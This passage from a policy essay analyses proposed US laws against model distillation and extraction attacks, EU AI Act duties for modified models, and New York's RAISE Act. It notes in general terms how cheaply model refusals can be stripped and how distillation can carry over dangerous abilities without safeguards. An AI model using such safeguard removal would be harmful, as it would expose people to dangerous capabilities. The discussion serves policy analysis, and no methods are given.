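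The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, would make both options mandatory. Just Security argues that discretion gives the government more leverage, since it can offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stops distilling. The BLADE Act would preserve some of that leverage by letting the president waive the requirements for a particular company after certifying to Congress that the waiver is in the national interest.

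Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised taking of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must have got around access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials could infer the attacker's purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the coordinated use of many accounts, and any match between the requests and another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same evidence in its reports.

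Neither definition mentions safety, so a laboratory that distilled Claude and gave the student model excellent safeguards would face the same penalties as one that discarded every refusal. The bills also protect only American-owned closed models from foreign copiers, so an American start-up that broke Anthropic's terms would risk only a lawsuit.

The sponsors' safety argument is that slowing copiers down gives developers time. George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that each month gained could go into building safeguards. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) makes a similar argument for the House bill. The argument is reasonable if American developers use the time for safety, but none of the four bills would require them to.

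A bipartisan bill would let AI developers share information about copiers. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, the announcement from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes developers coordinating their responses to attacks. Just Security reports that fear of antitrust law had limited such cooperation. Competition law had the opposite effect on IBM, pushing it to share information with clone makers.

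Just Security wrote in the spring that the House bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that by 4 December the leaders of both houses had agreed to add three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to the defence bill, but mentions no distillation bill. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

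Even if BLADE became law on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have 210 days, until 29 July 2027, to make its first additions to the Entity List. At its recent pace, Moonshot could release another major model before then.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a public rule that a copy must be safe, because it applies to whoever puts a model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Its rules don't depend on whether the company copied the model or whether the original developer objects.

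The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. They must also document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, though most open-weight models are exempt from this. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Even if the provider of such a model publishes the weights, it must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

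The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, although providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. A withdrawal order could remove a model from official download pages, but not from the computers of people who already have it.

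A laboratory that distils Claude into its own model is the provider of the new model and has all of a provider's duties. Someone who modifies another company's model often has none of those duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

This threshold is far too high to cover the removal of refusals. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore dangerous knowledge to their filtered models, they used about 0.06 per cent as much text as in the original training. If computing power rises in proportion to text, that is about one six-hundredth of the Commission's threshold. The Heretic program also needs little computing power. Someone who publishes an uncensored model would therefore usually escape a provider's duties, even though they made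 the change that matters most for safety.

The high threshold protects thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models for harmless purposes, few of which could afford the tests that the Act expects of a large developer. But the computing power used in a modification is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's safety. A rule aimed at copies could instead apply to anyone who knowingly removes safeguards from a highly capable model and publishes the result.

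The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model distilled from a very large one as a "frontier model" if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. But the Act's safety duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, so a copier that had spent less would have escaped them. The governor negotiated changes to the Act before she signed it that December.

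### The case against strong rights over answers

Some critics think developers already have too much control over what customers do with their models' answers. eWeek cites Stanford's Alpaca and Microsoft's Orca as examples of research that trained smaller models on the output of larger ones. Stanford made Alpaca in 2023 from about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. It allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developing competing models.

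Safety researchers need this freedom too. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on o1-mini's answers and found that refusals can transfer badly. If developers could forbid all such training, they could also keep outsiders from finding out whether copies of their models are safe.

More than 60 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI and describing distillation as a common technique. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or open-weight tools, so they gain when models spread. Anthropic, which has more to lose from distillation, did not sign. But even the government agencies that accused the Chinese companies called distillation legitimate and useful in a joint advisory quoted in *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026).

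A developer that defends its own training as fair use will also find it awkward to argue that nobody may learn from its model. AI companies trained their models partly on books and articles without the authors' agreement, and many of those authors are suing. Max Pritt, a lawyer who represents authors in such cases, complained that the government had concentrated on protecting technology companies' property while saying little about everyone else's.

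Developers can reply that they spend billions of dollars on a model, and that a rival who can copy it cheaply has less reason to do original work. In an article published by the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado accepts that large-scale distillation is a real threat and wants Congress to act. She also warns that a distilled model can keep dangerous abilities while losing its safeguards. But she thinks the House bill relies too much on terms of service and could discourage legitimate research.

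The text of BLADE supports her concern. It covers any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, with no minimum size and no general exception for research. A Canadian university that trained one small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would fit the definition. The Commerce Department would probably ignore such a project, but a cautious university might cancel it anyway.

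Congress could avoid most of this harm by dropping the part of the definition that depends only on breaking the developer's terms. The campaigns that Anthropic described used false identities, resold accounts and sometimes stolen cards, so a law against fraudulent access would still cover them. A researcher who obtained access honestly would then face at most a dispute with the developer. If Congress also wanted distilled models to be safe, it would have to write a separate requirement that applied whether or not their developers had permission to copy.
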